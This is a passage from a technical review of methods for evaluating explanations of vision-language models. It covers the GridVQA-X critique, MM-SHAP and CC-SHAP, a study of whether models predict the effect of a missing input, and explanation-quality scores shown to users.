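The framework's claim that the targets and anchors are the only correct explanation rests on the assumption that changing any other object leaves the answer the same. This assumption fails when a red square moves from the right of the circle to the left, which adds one to the count. Even with the scene fixed, the argument only shows which objects matter to the question, and the model may use others. For example, a model could count all five red squares in a scene and subtract the two on the right. It would always be correct, and a faithful map of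 it would have to mark those two squares. High accuracy on pure scenes rules out the shortcuts but doesn't show which correct procedure the model uses.

The standard for interaction is also doubtful. The shortcut model needs both inputs, just like the model in the question about the cups, because it has to match the words "red square" with red squares in the picture. EMAP's 60% may be right, because interaction measures how much the inputs depend on each other, not whether the model understands "left of".

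Belsare and colleagues expect interaction to increase with every anchor in the spatial model, but EMAP's interaction share fell from 0.82 with one anchor to 0.67 with three. The distribution of answers may explain part of the drop. In sparse scenes with three anchors, the correct count is 1 in 37% of cases, so the model has a fair chance of guessing it from the question alone, and its output depends less on combining the question with the image.

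A random map for comparison would have made the other figures easier to interpret. In crowded grids, the correct objects can cover much of the picture, so even a meaningless map can place a large share of its importance on them. The researchers notice this with DIME, whose share rose in dense scenes while the precision of its maps didn't improve.

They acknowledge that flat grids of shapes lack the noise of real photographs and that the questions cover little beyond position, colour and shape. Repeating the test on a general model wouldn't be simple. Qwen3-VL-30B correctly answered only 20% of one group of sparse counting questions with a single anchor, so it isn't clear what procedure an explanation of its answers should reveal.

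The two benchmarks' rankings can't be checked against each other, because the benchmarks have no method in common. Ky and colleagues left out MultiSHAP because it would take too long on current models. Computing time is a general obstacle for joint explanations. *LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by fitting one simple model to the image and text together, much as LIME does for an image. This requires relatively few runs of the original model.

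### Does the written explanation draw on the same evidence?

A vision-language model can also explain its output in words. *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023) lists datasets for evaluating such explanations, including VQA-X, which pairs questions about images with reasons written by people. Comparing a model's reasons with the human-written ones measures plausibility, as does comparing a saliency map with a hand-drawn box.

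Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, instead trace the answer and the explanation back to the input. Their first measure, MM-SHAP, is the share of the total contribution that comes from each type of input:

1. For each word the model writes, compute the Shapley value of every image patch and every input token.
2. Divide these values by the sum of their absolute values, so that each written word counts equally.
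3. Average over all the written words.
4. Add up the absolute values separately for text, $\Phi_T$, and image, $\Phi_I$.

The text share is $\Phi_T/(\Phi_T+\Phi_I)$. It is 50% in all three pneumonia examples, so MM-SHAP measures how much each input contributes but not whether they interact.

Four models with 7 billion parameters, released between October 2023 and August 2024, had text shares of 85 to 97% when they answered questions from the VQA dataset. The image mattered more when they explained their answers, lowering the text share by 1 to 30 percentage points. The drop was larger when the models reasoned before answering than when they justified their answers afterwards.

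The text includes the question and the instructions, and removing "answer yes or no" can change the first word of the answer as much as removing the photograph. A text share of 90% therefore doesn't mean that the model barely used the image. Comparing the text shares for answers and explanations is more informative, although their prompts also differ.

CC-SHAP, the second measure, compares how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It is 1 if the contributions are in identical proportions, 0 if they are uncorrelated and −1 if they are opposite. On multiple-choice questions about whether captions fit images, the three older models had negative scores and the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, had positive ones. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would make little use of the image when answering but then use it to explain the answer.

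A CC-SHAP score can be low just because the answer and the explanation serve different purposes. The answer may be a single letter, while the explanation has to name the objects in the picture. A low score is therefore a warning, not proof that the explanation is false. A model can also rely on the right patch and still describe it wrongly, so a high score doesn't prove that the explanation is true.

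Other tests edit the prompt and check whether the answer changes without the explanation mentioning the edit. These tests often gave scores of exactly 0% or 100% on open-ended questions, partly because it is hard to decide whether an answer has changed. For example, a model first said a horse was "on the sidewalk" and, after an edit, gave the more accurate answer "city intersection".

### Do models know when they need the missing input?

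A model's statement about its own inputs can be easier to check than a free-form explanation. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models only one of two inputs. They asked each model to answer, to predict its answer with both inputs, and to state whether the one input was sufficient. They then restored the missing input and compared the model's new answer with its prediction.

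The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The figures below are medians over the models and the two possible missing inputs.

| Task | Answers the model expected to change | Answers that changed | Changed answers where the model had called its input insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from a plot summary and a poster | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
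| Symmetry of a function, given as text and as a picture | 0% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Maximum flow through a network, given as text and as a picture | 0% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Driving questions, from two sets of three cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |

Answers changed more often than the models predicted in 78 of 80 settings, and in the other two the answers never changed. The models' main fault was labeling inputs insufficient too rarely. When they used that label on the film and driving tasks, it was usually correct.

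The 70.1% for films comes from a strict rule that counts any difference in the list of genres. A looser rule lowered it to 62.9%. The wording of the prompt mattered more, because it described repeating the current answer as acceptable. When the researchers removed this hint for two models, the median share of film answers that the models predicted would change rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across four alternative wordings and all the tasks, actual change still exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 cases. The main tests ran without extended reasoning, though it made little difference in the two small models the researchers tested with it.

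The same study also gave the models both inputs and asked what answer each input would have supported alone. This sorts the answers much as the pneumonia table does, by whether the model needs both inputs or can manage with either. For the film task, pooled over all ten models:

| What reproduces the answer | According to the models | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Only the poster | 8.3% | 16.9% |
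| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither one alone | 14.3% | 38.0% |

The models thus needed the combination more often than their statements indicated. On the driving questions, however, their statements matched the set of cameras with the annotated evidence more often than their behaviour did. Javadov and colleagues warn that a model can name the right cameras even when its answer did not depend on them.

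### Scores that help people judge an answer

Some people have to rely on a written explanation because they can't see the image, such as blind users of a visual assistant. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, propose two scores to show next to the explanation. For visual fidelity, GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image and answers them. The score is the share of "yes" answers. Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with all the options:

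$$\frac{P(\text{explanation implies the chosen answer})}{\sum_{\text{all options}}P(\text{explanation implies that option})}$$

In one example, a model answers that a photograph shows noon, and its explanation mentions a clock and the shadows but not the time on the clock. The explanation implies "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but it also implies the correct answer, "afternoon", with a probability of 0.72, so its contrastiveness is only 0.57. Its visual fidelity is 0.50, and the product of the two scores is about 0.29.

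Participants saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was correct. They could answer "unsure", and the accuracy figures exclude those responses. Each version of the study had 30 participants and 300 judgements per dataset. On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, showing the product of the scores raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over showing the explanation alone. Participants also believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often. The study included a group that saw random scores, so the improvement doesn't come merely from seeing a number. The name of the score made almost no difference.

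The result shows that the scores help people decide when to trust an answer, but it doesn't show that the explanation reveals how the model reached that answer. A model may recognise an officer by his cap but mention his badge in the explanation, which still gets a perfect visual fidelity score if the badge is in the photograph. The score also gives users what is partly a second opinion from GPT-4o, which can see the image when they can't. Adding a group that sees only whether GPT-4o agrees with the answer would show how much the explanation itself contributes.

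### How these tests differ from tests of image maps

| Framework | What changes | What counts as good | Does it measure stability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion for image maps | Pixels | Marked pixels have a large effect | No, separate tests do |
| COSE | The image or the model | The map changes only when the label does | Yes |
| Agarwal's criteria | Whole inputs, marked parts and small details | The explanation follows the output | Required, but shown with one example |
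| Synergy score | Patches and words, separately and together | Marked parts have a large joint effect | No |
| GridVQA-X | The training data and the scene | The map marks targets and anchors, and differs between the models | No |
| MM-SHAP and CC-SHAP | Combinations of patches and words | For CC-SHAP, the answer and explanation use the same evidence | No |
| Missing-input test | A whole input | The model correctly predicts its own behaviour | Only for the wording of the prompt |
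| Visual fidelity and contrastiveness | Nothing | The explanation fits the image and rules out other answers | No |

The joint frameworks change more of the input than image tests do, but they mostly omit the checks that come first for image maps, and none includes the weight randomisation test. GridVQA-X comes closest to these checks because, like the label test, it compares two copies of a model trained on different data.

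Stability needs more attention here because joint effects are harder to measure than single ones. The effect of removing an image is the difference between two outputs, while a joint effect combines four. If harmless changes to the input make each output vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.07 for the image effect and 0.10 for the joint effect. An evaluator could measure this variation by repeating the noise and rewording tests from the previous section and comparing joint effects instead of maps.
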